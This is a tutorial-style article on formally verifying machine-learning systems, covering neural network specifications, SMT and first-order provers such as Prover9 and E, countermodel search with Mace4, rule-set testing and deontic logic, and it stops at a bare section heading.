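# Formal Verification of Machine-Learning Systems by Theorem Proving

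## What it means to prove something about a learned system

Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to prove that a computer system meets a precisely stated requirement. It began with programs that people wrote by hand. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts how Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a small routine for computing factorials always finishes and returns the right number. Aircraft makers now use formal methods on flight software, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021). Machine-learning systems are a newer subject for such proofs. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets their behaviour by adjusting the numbers inside the system until its answers fit a collection of examples. The trained system still carries out a definite sequence of arithmetic steps on each input, so we can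 prove statements about what it computes.

Turing could compare a factorial routine with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but no such definition exists for "this photograph shows a dog". Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that anyone who could write one down would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, for example that slightly altering a picture does not change its label, or that a loan decision does not depend on gender. Albarghouthi agrees with those who think choosing the right property is harder than proving it.

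### The trained system as a fixed function

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. In the networks that verifiers handle, this function is most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z) for an input z. Training sets the weights and biases. After training they are fixed, and the network is a function from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. A classifier has one output number per label, and its answer is the label with the highest number.

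Bollig gives a network, small enough to write out in full, that computes the larger of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its three ReLU units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and its output adds the first two values and subtracts the third. Since max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) = x₂, the output equals max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is x₁ when x₁ > x₂ and x₂ otherwise.

A decision tree is a set of nested tests. A tree for loan applications might first refuse anyone with an income below 30,000, then refuse any remaining applicant whose debts exceed half their income and approve the rest. Each input follows one path from the first test to a final answer, so answering a question about the whole tree means checking a finite list of paths, each with a handful of comparisons. Urban and Miné report that verification researchers at first neglected single trees because they are much easier to verify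 than neural networks. Researchers have done more work on ensembles, which combine the answers of many trees.

### From a specification to a contradiction

A specification is a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. It usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which the outputs must meet. Albarghouthi's smallest example, for a function that adds 1 to its input, is "if x ≤ 0.1, then x + 1 ≤ 1." This specification is false, because x = 0.1 gives 1.1. A concrete case like this, in which the assumptions hold but the claimed property fails, is called a counterexample or, in logic, a countermodel.

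Real specifications have the same form. One well-studied network advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It scores each manoeuvre and chooses the one with the lowest score. Part of its specification requires that if the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing is below 1,500. Other specifications compare two runs of the same network. For example, a fairness property can require that any two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, receive the same decision.

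A prover accepts only formulas, so the first step is to encode the system and its specification as formulas. Weighted sums become equations. For a ReLU, Bollig replaces y = max(0, z) with two cases: either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. Joining the formulas for all the units yields one formula that is true exactly when the outputs are those the network computes from the inputs.

Most automatic provers then work by refutation: they assume that the property fails and look for a contradiction. Take a network with a single unit, y = max(0, 2x + 1), and the specification that y ≤ 3 whenever x lies between 0 and 1. The prover receives four statements, the last of which is the negated property:

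- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- z = 2x + 1
- (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)
- y > 3

The first two statements put z between 1 and 3. The third makes y equal to z, so y is at most 3 and the fourth statement cannot hold. Because no values of x, y and z make all four statements true, the set is unsatisfiable, or "unsat" in a solver's output. This is the desired result here, since it means the property holds for every one of the infinitely many values of x. If the specification said y ≤ 2 instead, the fourth statement would be y > 2 and the set would be satisfiable ("sat"), with x = 1 and y = 3 as a counterexample.

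Refutation also works without numbers. Suppose that every loan application goes to a clerk or to a model, and that every application either of them handles is entered in the same log. It follows that the log contains at least one application. To prove this by refutation, assume that the log contains none, and take any application (first-order logic presupposes that at least one thing exists). No clerk handled it, because it would then be in the log. So the model handled it, which also puts it in the log and contradicts the assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) gives an argument of the same form in formal notation. The proof takes 21 lines when the program blindly combines every pair of formulas and eight when each step builds on the one before.

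A sound prover never reports a false property as proved; a program that answered "proved" to the claim about x + 1 above would be unsound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a complete verifier as one that reaches a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A method can easily be sound without being complete. For example, a program might track only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Asked whether x − x ≤ 0 for x between 0 and 1, it subtracts one range from the other, gets a range from −1 to 1, and cannot confirm the claim, although it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks soundness higher, since an incomplete program only fails to prove some truths, while an unsound one can derive falsehoods from true premises. Urban and Miné note that complete verifiers for neural networks are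 typically sound only for exact real numbers, not for the rounded numbers computers use.

### Three kinds of prover

No program can decide, for every program and every property, whether the property holds. A verification tool therefore has to give up full automation, generality or completeness, according to Urban and Miné. The provers that people use on learned systems fall into three families, which differ in what they give up.

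| Kind of prover | What it accepts | What it returns | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order prover (Prover9, E) | Assumptions and a conclusion in logic with "for all", "there exists" and equality | A proof, a report that no proof exists, or nothing before time runs out | Writing the formulas |
| SMT solver (Z3) | Formulas that mix logic with arithmetic or other theories | "Unsat", "sat" with concrete values, or "unknown" | Writing the encoding, or a program that generates it |
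| Interactive theorem prover (Isabelle, Lean, Agda, Imandra) | Definitions, statements and proofs in a very expressive logic | Acceptance of a proof, or an error at the step that fails | Stating the theorem and supplying the proof, increasingly with AI |

First-order provers suit written rules with many general statements and little arithmetic. They derive new formulas from old ones by rules such as resolution and superposition. Their weakness is that first-order validity is only semi-decidable. Given unlimited time, a suitable procedure will find a proof of every conclusion that follows from the assumptions, but no procedure can recognise every conclusion that does not follow. A user whose prover stops after an hour without a proof has therefore learned very little, because the prover might have found one a minute later or might have gone on searching for ever.

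It helps to look for a countermodel at the same time. Prover9 has a companion program, Mace4, which *Prover9 Manual Version 2009-11A* (2009) describes as a search for finite structures that satisfy a given set of statements. If those statements include the negated conclusion, any structure it finds is a counterexample. The help text of the joint interface, *Prover9-Mace4 v05*, suggests running both programs concurrently. This settles many questions, but Mace4 can't find a countermodel when all of them are infinite. For example, suppose every entry in a log has a later entry, and anything later than a later entry is itself later. It does not follow that some entry is later than itself, as the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on show, but every countermodel to that claim is infinite.

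SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers are the natural choice for trained networks and trees, where nearly everything is arithmetic. Bollig proves that every question about a ReLU network in a broad specification language translates into linear real arithmetic, the logic of weighted sums and comparisons. This logic is decidable, which means that some algorithm always stops with the right answer. That algorithm may take a long time, because the ReLU cases make even simple safety questions NP-complete, as Urban and Miné explain, and no known method for NP-complete problems avoids an explosion of work in the worst case. A timeout therefore means something different from what it means with Prover9, because an answer certainly exists and the solver has not reached it. A timeout is not evidence for the property in either case.

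Interactive theorem provers give up automation, but their users can state almost any theorem, and a small trusted core of the program checks every step. In 2021, Urban and Miné wrote that what these tools could prove was limited by the user's ingenuity, time and dedication. AI systems have since taken over much of that labour. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete Lean proof of the theorem that the company's model Claude had written largely autonomously in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes formalizing two joint research papers in Lean within a month with the help of language models, after only about ten hours of classes.

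Those ten hours went towards learning to read the formal statement, a skill people still need. Lean certifies that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement means what its author believes. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, 2026) opens its advice on reading Lean with this point. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem and compile, but state a falsehood, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI released 290 papers with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and by Xena's count the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. A neural network's specification also has to be read to check that it means what its author believes.

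### A proof over a set and a test on a sample

Bollig follows the network that computes a maximum with a second one of the same shape but with less tidy weights. Its output is

0.07 + 0.24·max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂).

It is hard to tell what this network computes by looking at it. In three trial runs, the inputs (3, 2) give 3.049, (4, 9) give 9.026 and (4, 93) give 92.79, so the network seems to return roughly the larger input. If we specify that the output must lie within 1 of the larger input, all three tests pass.

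For inputs between 0 and 10, the specification is true and can be proved by a short case analysis. Each ReLU is either on or off, and each combination makes the output a linear expression. The largest error over all the cases is 0.853, at the input (10, 0). For inputs between −100 and 100, the specification is false. At (−100, −50), all three units return 0 and the output is 0.07, although the larger input is −50. A thousand more tests between 0 and 10 would have passed without revealing this failure. The proof does not reveal it either, because it covers every input in the set defined by its precondition but none outside it.

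The gap between testing and proof becomes enormous with images. The most common specification for classifiers is local robustness, which requires the answer to stay the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, testing every combination of just the two extreme values allowed for each pixel would take 2⁷⁸⁴ runs, a number with 237 digits. A proof of local robustness covers all of those combinations and everything in between, but it applies only to inputs near the one given image.

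### What a proof can be about

People speak loosely of verifying "an AI system", but the formulas in a proof always describe something more definite. There are five main candidates.

The first is the set of written rules around a model, such as a bank's policy on who may receive a loan and when a human must review a refusal. A prover can show that the rules imply a certain protection or that two of them conflict. The proof concerns only the rules and would hold for any model, so it doesn't show what the model computes or whether anyone follows the rules.

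A proof can also be about a record of the system's past decisions. The record is a finite table, and a solver can prove, for instance, that no two applicants in it who differed only in gender received different answers. This does not establish how the system would treat an applicant who is not in the table.

A proof about the trained function itself covers those unseen applicants, provided they satisfy the precondition. As Albarghouthi stresses, it concerns only inputs and outputs, not how the network arrives at its answer. It also does not show whether the input numbers describe the world correctly or what other software does with the output.

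A proof can also be about a larger system, such as a network together with the aircraft it steers, each acting on the other over time. Such a proof comes closer to what passengers care about, but it needs a mathematical model of the aircraft and its surroundings, and it does not account for differences between that model and reality. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that few verification methods cover the whole chain from data to deployment, although a system is safe only if all its parts and their interactions are safe.

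Finally, a proof can concern a single output. This matters most for language models, which are far larger than the networks in verification benchmarks. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, those networks have at most a few million parameters, while some language models have hundreds of billions. A checker can translate one answer or proposed action into formulas and test it against a set of rules before anyone relies on it, but the result doesn't apply to the model's later outputs.

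## How Prover9 and E prove or refute a rule

Written rules need less translation into logic than other subjects of proof, because a policy is already a list of general statements. Suppose a lender has two rules: approve every applicant who has a high credit score and a sufficient income, and refuse every applicant with a fraud flag. The lender wants to prove that no applicant can receive both decisions. Prover9 and E test such claims by refutation, which means they assume the rules and the claim's denial, then search for a contradiction. The claim is false here, because an applicant with a high credit score and a sufficient income could also have a fraud flag, and repairing the rules takes more care than one might expect.

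### Turning rules into clauses

Both provers first convert every formula into clauses. A clause is a list of simple statements, some of them negated, joined by "or", and it holds for all values of its variables. Since "if A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", the two rules become

1. ¬HighScore(x) ∨ ¬Income(x) ∨ Approve(x)
2. ¬Flagged(x) ∨ Refuse(x)

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The denial of the claim is that some applicant receives both decisions. Clauses cannot express "some", so the program makes up a name for this applicant, say c:

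3. Approve(c)
4. Refuse(c)

A single made-up name isn't enough when the thing it names can differ from case to case. The rule "every refused applicant has a reviewer" allows different applicants to have different reviewers, so the program introduces a function r and writes ¬Refuse(x) ∨ Reviews(r(x), x), where r(x) is the reviewer of x. Logicians call r a Skolem function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the conversion preserves satisfiability, which is all a refutation needs, although the new clause may not be equivalent to the original formula. The conversion also makes formulas longer and proofs harder for people to read.

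### Resolution

Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, and joins the remaining parts into a new clause. For example, p ∨ q and ¬q ∨ r give p ∨ r. If nothing remains, the result is the empty clause, which is always false, so the clauses used to derive it cannot all be true.

Before statements with variables can cancel, the program has to find a substitution that makes them identical, a step called unification. Replacing x with c makes Approve(x) match Approve(c). Replacing x with c and y with r(c) makes Reviews(r(x), x) match Reviews(y, c). The program always uses the most general substitution that works, so one step can cover infinitely many cases. Earlier methods had to generate those cases one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Robinson's 1965 introduction of resolution with unification among the most important developments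 in the field.

Resolution also needs a second rule, factoring, which merges matching statements within one clause. The clauses Approve(x) ∨ Approve(y) and ¬Approve(x) ∨ ¬Approve(y) contradict each other, because x and y may be the same applicant. But resolving them cancels one statement from each and leaves a clause with two statements, so repeating the step never produces the empty clause. Factoring shortens the original clauses to Approve(x) and ¬Approve(x), which resolve to the empty clause. With factoring, resolution is refutation complete, which means that for any contradictory set of clauses, some finite series of steps produces the empty clause.

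The lender's four clauses allow no inference step. Approve and Refuse are never negated, and HighScore, Income and Flagged occur only in negated form, so no two literals can cancel. The clauses are therefore satisfiable, and the claim does not follow from the rules.

### Finding the countermodel with Mace4

Prover9's companion Mace4 can produce a concrete case in which the claim fails. It fixes the number of objects in an imagined world and tries to fill in a table for every predicate and function so that all the clauses hold, going back to change an earlier entry whenever it hits a conflict. If c is the only applicant, there are five yes-or-no entries and therefore 32 possible worlds. Eight of them satisfy all four clauses, including these two:

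| | HighScore(c) | Income(c) | Flagged(c) | Approve(c) | Refuse(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First countermodel | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Second countermodel | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the first countermodel, the lender both approves and refuses an applicant with a low score, too little income and no flag. This breaks neither rule, because neither applies to that applicant. In the second countermodel, both rules apply and require opposite decisions. A lender would probably think of the second case without a prover, but the first is easier to miss.

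By default, Mace4 starts its search with two objects, according to TPTP's *Entrants' System Descriptions* (2026), a collection in which developers describe their own provers. It would therefore find a countermodel with a second applicant, who makes no difference to the argument, unless the user changes the setting to start with one.

The proof search stops by itself in this example, but often it doesn't. Suppose the lender adds that every applicant has a guarantor who is also an applicant. From Applicant(c), unrestricted resolution derives Applicant(g(c)), then Applicant(g(g(c))), and so on forever. Mace4 can satisfy the same rule with a single object by making c its own guarantor. Prover9's manual therefore recommends using Mace4 to avoid hopeless proof searches and to debug specifications. If Mace4 finds no countermodel with up to ten objects, that doesn't amount to a proof, because there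 may still be one with eleven.

### Why "if" rules need "only if" rules

The lender can exclude all eight countermodels with two more rules. "Approve implies not flagged" and "Refuse implies flagged" become

5. ¬Approve(x) ∨ ¬Flagged(x)
6. ¬Refuse(x) ∨ Flagged(x)

and the prover now reaches a contradiction in three steps:

7. ¬Flagged(c), from clauses 3 and 5, with c for x
8. Flagged(c), from clauses 4 and 6, with c for x
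9. The empty clause, from clauses 7 and 8

The claim therefore follows from the rules, for any number of applicants. The proof does not use clauses 1 and 2, the lender's original rules, which state only when the lender must approve or refuse. A lender who both approved and refused every applicant would satisfy them. A proof that a decision never happens in some situation also needs rules that state when the decision is allowed. People tend to leave out these "only if" rules because human readers supply them without noticing, but a prover uses only the formulas it receives.

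### Contradictory rules prove everything

With the two new rules added, all four together imply that no applicant has a high score, a sufficient income and a fraud flag, which the lender surely didn't intend. If such an applicant, a, existed, clause 1 would give Approve(a) and clause 5 would then give ¬Flagged(a), contradicting the flag.

If the user adds the three facts about a to the assumptions, the assumptions contradict each other. A refutation prover can then prove any claim, including both that the lender approves everyone and that it approves no one. The prover looks for a contradiction between the assumptions and the denial of the claim, and here the assumptions alone produce one. The resulting proofs are worthless to the lender, although the prover is still sound, because anything follows from assumptions that cannot all be true.

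The assumptions must therefore be checked for consistency before anything is proved. The usual check is to run Mace4 on the assumptions alone, because any model it finds shows that they can all be true together. The check should include the facts about awkward cases such as a. Without those facts, the four rules have a model with a single applicant who has no score, income, flag or decision, so the check would pass and miss the contradiction. Reading the finished proof also helps, because if the denial of the claim appears nowhere in it, the assumptions are contradictory.

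The repair is to change the first rule so that a high score and a sufficient income lead to approval only when there is no flag. The lender then refuses a and does not approve a, and all the rules hold. The proof that no applicant receives both decisions still works, because it uses only clauses 5 and 6.

### Equality and term ordering

The loan rules contain no equations, but many rule sets do. Suppose the guarantor of a is b, written g(a) = b, and the guarantor of a is flagged, written Flagged(g(a)). Resolution alone can derive Flagged(b) only if the user adds axioms that let equals replace equals in every predicate and function, and these axioms generate many useless clauses. Paramodulation is an inference rule that makes the replacement directly. It unifies one side of an equation with a term inside another clause and replaces that term with the other side.

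Unrestricted paramodulation can generate ever larger terms without end. The equation g(a) = a simplifies g(a) to a, but applied in reverse it turns a into g(a), then g(g(a)), and so on. Provers prevent this with a term ordering, which determines when one term counts as larger than another. In the Knuth–Bendix ordering (KBO), every symbol has a weight, and the term with the greater total weight is larger. A ranking of the symbols breaks ties, and no variable may occur more often in the smaller term than in the larger one, so that the comparison stays valid whatever replaces the variables. In the lexicographic path ordering (LPO), the ranking of the symbols comes first, so a short term can count as larger than a long one.

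Superposition is paramodulation under such an ordering. It never replaces a smaller term with a larger one, and it works only on the largest literals in a clause or on a negated literal that the program has selected. These limits remove a huge number of steps, yet the method remains refutation complete. Both provers also use equations as one-way rewrite rules, which Prover9's developers call demodulation. With x + 0 = x, for example, they can replace any term of the form t + 0 with t and discard the longer version. Some equations, such as x + y = y + x, have no larger side under any such ordering, because exchanging x and y would reverse the comparison. The prover has to consider both directions of these equations.

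### The given-clause loop

Completeness only guarantees that a proof exists, and the program still has to find it among an enormous number of possible steps. Prover9 and E both organise the search around one clause at a time, the "given clause". They keep a set of processed clauses, which starts out empty, and a set of unprocessed ones, which starts with the input. In outline, the program repeats the following steps:

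1. Choose an unprocessed clause and simplify it.
2. Make every permitted inference between it and the processed clauses, and move it to the processed set.
3. Simplify the new clauses and delete those that are redundant.
4. Add the remaining new clauses to the unprocessed set.

A clause is redundant if, for instance, a more general one is already present. Approve(x) covers every applicant, so the program can delete Approve(c). This kind of deletion is called subsumption. The 21-line refutation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same special case of a more general clause six times because it does not use subsumption.

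The choice of given clause matters most. Provers favour short clauses because they are closer to the empty clause, but a prover that always took the shortest might never reach a long clause that the proof needs. Prover9 therefore takes the lightest clause most of the time and the oldest at regular intervals. E scores clauses mainly by counting symbols, and can also favour those that share many symbols with the claim. ManKier's *eprover*, a copy of E's manual page, warns that always choosing the newest clause makes the search incomplete.

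The search ends in one of three ways. If the program derives the empty clause, it has proved the claim. If it runs out of unprocessed clauses, it has made every inference its strategy allows, and if that strategy is complete, the claim does not follow. If it reaches a time or memory limit, the question remains open.

According to the TPTP descriptions, the 2009 version of Prover9 does not guarantee completeness, so the clauses may still be contradictory when it stops without a proof. Schulz, who wrote E, describes it as sound and complete for clauses with equality, but some of its options give up completeness for speed. *The Equational Theorem Prover E*, the prover's README, states that the recommended automatic mode may leave out some axioms when a problem has many thousands of them, and that a separate mode keeps them all. According to ManKier's page, E detects when a user has chosen an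 incomplete option and then does not report "satisfiable" merely because it has run out of clauses. The page also notes that E treats an empty input file as satisfiable because it contains no contradiction, so if a larger system that uses E fails to write the rules to the file, the output can look like a real result. An option makes E return an error instead.

### How the two provers differ

Prover9 applies resolution and paramodulation as separate rules. E treats everything as an equation, so Approve(c) becomes Approve(c) = true. To derive clause 7 above, E replaces Approve(c) with "true" in clause 5. This leaves "true ≠ true, or Flagged(c) ≠ true", and E deletes the first part because it can never hold. Prover9 also uses unprocessed clauses to simplify others, which can shorten a proof but takes time when there are millions of them. E does not use unprocessed clauses until it selects them.

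| | Prover9 | E |
|---|---|---|
| Calculus | Resolution and paramodulation | Superposition |
| Role of unprocessed clauses | Available for simplification (Otter loop) | None until selected (DISCOUNT loop) |
| Term orderings | KBO, LPO and RPO (recursive path ordering) | KBO and LPO |
| Built-in strategies | 96 | 420 |
| Input language | Its own notation; also TPTP since 2026 | TPTP or its own older format, LOP |
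| Recent version | 2026-6A | 3.5.14 |
| Maintainers | Jeffrey Machado and Larry Lesyna | Stephan Schulz, with contributors |

Both provers run several strategies on each problem, because a problem that is practically unsolvable under one ordering may be easy under another. Schulz tested about 1,615 strategies to arrive at E's 420. Prover9 now selects and orders its strategies with a small decision tree, which its developers trained on the TPTP library of test problems. This learned component does not endanger soundness, because it only influences which permitted steps the program tries and in what order.

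The two input languages look similar but treat names differently. Prover9's notation for the lender's first rule is `high_score(x) & income(x) -> approve(x).` In TPTP notation it is

`fof(r1, axiom, ![X]: ((high_score(X) & income(X)) => approve(X))).`

Here `![X]` means "for every X", and variables start with a capital letter. In Prover9's own notation, any name that starts with a letter from u to z is a variable unless a quantifier or setting changes this. A user who enters `approve(zoe).` to record one decision therefore tells Prover9 that the lender approves everyone.

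E has been maintained more steadily than Prover9. Schulz still maintains it at DHBW Stuttgart, a university in Germany. On December 3, 2026, the *eprover* page of Debian, a Linux distribution, listed 3.5.14 as the newest version of E and 3.5.1 as the one Debian supplied. Prover9 had no official release for more than 16 years after its author, William McCune, published version 2009-11A. Debian's *News for package ladr* records that Debian dropped it in December 2019. In March 2026, Prover9's home page announced LADR-2026, a substantial revision by Machado and Lesyna, and recommended that all users install it. The revision still accepts old input files and leaves McCune's inference algorithms unchanged, but it adds parallel search and handles large rule sets better. In the developers' own tests, it improved on the 2009 version by roughly a third.

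### Checking a proof with Ivy

A prover is a large program and may contain errors, but its proofs are much easier to check than to find. Prover9 comes with a tool called Prooftrans that can expand a proof until each line contains a single operation. Clause 7, for example, would take two lines. The first substitutes c for x in clause 5 to get ¬Approve(c) ∨ ¬Flagged(c), and the second resolves the result with clause 3. A separate program, Ivy, then checks each line. Ivy doesn't search for proofs, so it can be simple, and its developers verified it with ACL2, an interactive theorem prover. If an error in Prover9's search code produces an invalid step, Ivy should reject the proof.

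Prover9's 2009 version does not output a proof of the conversion from formulas to clauses, so a checker has to take the clauses as given. E's own checking tool skips every step that isn't in clause form. For six loan clauses, a person can inspect the conversion in a minute, but this isn't realistic for a policy with thousands of rules.

### Rules and ontologies, but not trained weights

First-order provers suit ontologies as well as policies like the lender's. Ontologies are formal catalogues of concepts, with statements such as "every mortgage is a loan". A newer prover, SUPr, works directly with SUMO, a large general-purpose ontology. Researchers have also used Prover9 on ethical theories and on the reasoning of language models. These rule sets can be large, but a given claim usually depends on only a few of the rules. So when a problem in TPTP notation has more than 128 axioms, Prover9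 now first selects those that seem relevant, judging by the symbols they share with the claim. It may miss a proof if it leaves out a needed rule, but any proof it finds still holds for the full set.

Numeric thresholds need extra clauses. Suppose the lender refuses every applicant with an income below 30,000 and approves every applicant with an income above 40,000, and the encoding uses the predicates Below30 and Above40. No income meets both conditions, but the encoding treats the predicates as unrelated, so Mace4 would report a countermodel in which someone earns less than 30,000 and more than 40,000 at once. The user can fix this by adding the clause ¬Below30(x) ∨ ¬Above40(x). Adding such clauses takes little work when a policy has only a few thresholds.

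Prover9 and E are impractical for verifying neural networks. Even to show that 2x + 1 is at most 3 when x is at most 1, a first-order prover needs axioms about how multiplication and addition preserve order, as well as facts such as 2 + 1 = 3. It also needs the axiom that if u ≤ v and v ≤ w, then u ≤ w. This axiom resolves with every inequality in the problem and with itself, which generates a large number of irrelevant clauses. A neural network involves far more arithmetic than this example. One that reads MNIST's 784-pixel digits and has 100 units in its first layer has 78,400 weights in that layer alone.

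Mace4 has an optional mode for whole-number arithmetic, but this doesn't cover trained weights, which are fractions, or pixel values, which form a continuous range. Some first-order provers combine their search with arithmetic. Vampire, one of the strongest, includes a copy of Z3. According to results published by TPTP, it won the arithmetic division of the 2023 prover contest, which E did not enter.

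## Testing a formal rule set with sentences it should prove or refute

The lender's repaired rules are consistent and imply that no applicant receives both decisions, but they still contain a serious mistake. Since "refuse" implies "flagged", the lender can never refuse an applicant without a fraud flag, however low the score and income. Someone can find this mistake by writing down a sentence that the rules should not imply, such as "the lender refuses only flagged applicants", and checking whether they imply it. Proving the one claim the lender had in mind does not reveal the mistake.

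Before anyone relies on a rule set, its author can test it by listing sentences that should follow from the rules and sentences that should not. For each sentence, a prover searches for a proof and a model finder searches for a countermodel. The author then compares the results with the list.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | Question | Passes when |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Can the rules and the facts of an awkward case all be true together? | The model finder finds a model |
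| Expected theorem | Does a sentence that should follow from the rules really follow? | The prover finds a proof |
| Expected non-theorem | Can a sentence that should not follow be false while the rules hold? | The model finder finds a countermodel |
| Vacuity | Can the sentence be false once the rules are removed? | The model finder finds a countermodel |

The lender's rules fail two such tests. "Every applicant receives a decision" should be a theorem, but Mace4 finds an unflagged applicant with a low score whom the lender neither approves nor refuses. The rules also include "The lender refuses only flagged applicants", which should not be a theorem.

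One repair is to make the lender refuse exactly those applicants who have a flag, a low score or too little income. Both tests then pass, but the original theorem fails, because the rules still allow the lender to approve an unflagged applicant with a low score, whom it must now also refuse. Adding a rule that approval requires a high score, sufficient income and no flag restores the theorem. All the tests therefore have to run again after every change, as in ordinary programming.

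Vacuity tests catch sentences that look like requirements but hold whatever the rules are, such as "Every flagged applicant whom the lender approves has a flag." It is harder to spot a sentence that holds only because the rules exclude every case it covers. For example, "Every applicant who receives both decisions also receives an apology" holds because the rules ensure that no applicant receives both. To catch this, the author can use the model finder to look for a case in which the sentence's condition is true.

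If the prover and the model finder both run out of time, the test is inconclusive. This is true even when the sentence was not supposed to follow from the rules, because only a countermodel shows that it does not.

### A logic for obligations

The loan rules describe what the lender does, but many policies describe what someone ought to do, which may not happen. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* relates it to a centuries-old comparison of obligation with necessity and of permission with possibility. The central operator of deontic logic is O, where OA means "A is obligatory". A is forbidden if O¬A holds and permitted otherwise. In standard deontic logic, OA is true when A holds in every ideal world. It follows that A and ¬A are never both obligatory, and that if A and "A implies B" are both obligatory,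 so is B. Researchers have applied deontic formulas to recorded loan and recidivism decisions, as a later section describes.

Whether a sentence A is obligatory cannot depend only on whether A is true. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) have students test the same point for knowledge. If whether Carla knows A depended only on whether A is true, she would know every true sentence as soon as she knew one. By the same reasoning, if one true sentence were obligatory, every true sentence would be obligatory.

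First-order provers such as Prover9 have no operator for obligation. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) describe two simple ways to add one and consider both flawed. Treating obligation as an ordinary predicate is fast but quickly leads to inconsistencies. Describing the whole deontic logic inside first-order logic is accurate but can be slow. Their own program replaces each formula about belief or obligation with a new symbol before calling the first-order prover, so the prover cannot make substitutions inside the formula. The program then applies separate rules for belief and obligation and calls the prover again.

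### Lokhorst's test of seven logics

The philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst used the accurate but slow method in a 2011 design for a robot whose software tests its own principles of moral reasoning. In this encoding, whole formulas are objects, and the predicate `P` marks the provable ones. "If A, then A is obligatory" becomes `P(i(x,o(x)))`, with `i` for "implies" and `o` for "obligatory".

The principles under test came from Ernst Mally, who published the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926. Mally wrote u for whatever is unconditionally obligatory, and "A requires B" for "if A, then B is obligatory". The five axioms are:

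1. If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C.
2. If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires both together.
3. A requires B exactly when "A implies B" is obligatory.
4. u is obligatory.
5. u does not require its own negation.

The axioms imply that A is obligatory if and only if A is the case, although they look harmless. Almost all later deontic logicians have found this unacceptable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic* (2002). The "if" half of this equivalence has a short proof in ordinary logic. Suppose A is true. Then u implies A, because anything implies a truth. A also requires u, because u is obligatory in any case. A therefore requires A by the first axiom, so A is obligatory.

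The proof uses the principle that anything implies a truth, which some logics reject. Lokhorst therefore kept Mally's axioms and varied the logic underneath them. The seven candidates were a weak logic of strict implication, Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic, intuitionistic logic and four relevance logics (R, RM, RM3 and KR), which require some connection between the two sides of an implication. Three of the four test formulas should not follow, and the fourth should:

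- T1: if A is the case, then A is obligatory (undesirable).
- T2: if A is obligatory, then A is the case (undesirable).
- T3: if "A or B" is obligatory, then A is obligatory or B is obligatory (undesirable).
- D: if A is obligatory, then not-A is not obligatory (desirable).

For each logic and formula, Prover9 searched for a proof while MaGIC and Mace4 searched for countermodels. A short script ran the programs in parallel until one finished. The software would reject a logic as soon as one formula gave the wrong result, and accept it once all four gave the right one. In the table, "yes" means the formula follows and "no" means it has a countermodel.

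| Formula | Strict | Łukasiewicz | Intuitionistic | R | RM | RM3 | KR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (should be no) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| T2 (should be no) | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| T3 (should be no) | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| D (should be yes) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Only KR passes all four tests. R proves none of the undesirable formulas, but it also fails to prove the desirable one, so it would have passed if the tests had covered only undesirable formulas.

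Most cases were easy, but Prover9 needed several hours to prove T1 and T2 in Łukasiewicz's logic, and each proof is about a hundred lines long. The short proof of T1 uses the assumption A twice, which this logic does not generally allow. Anyone who had stopped Prover9 after an hour and concluded that T1 and T2 were unprovable would have been wrong. Finding the countermodel to T3 in intuitionistic logic also took some human ingenuity. R and KR are undecidable, so the programs could have run forever on either, though this did not happen with these formulas.

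### Singh's tests of Kant's universal law

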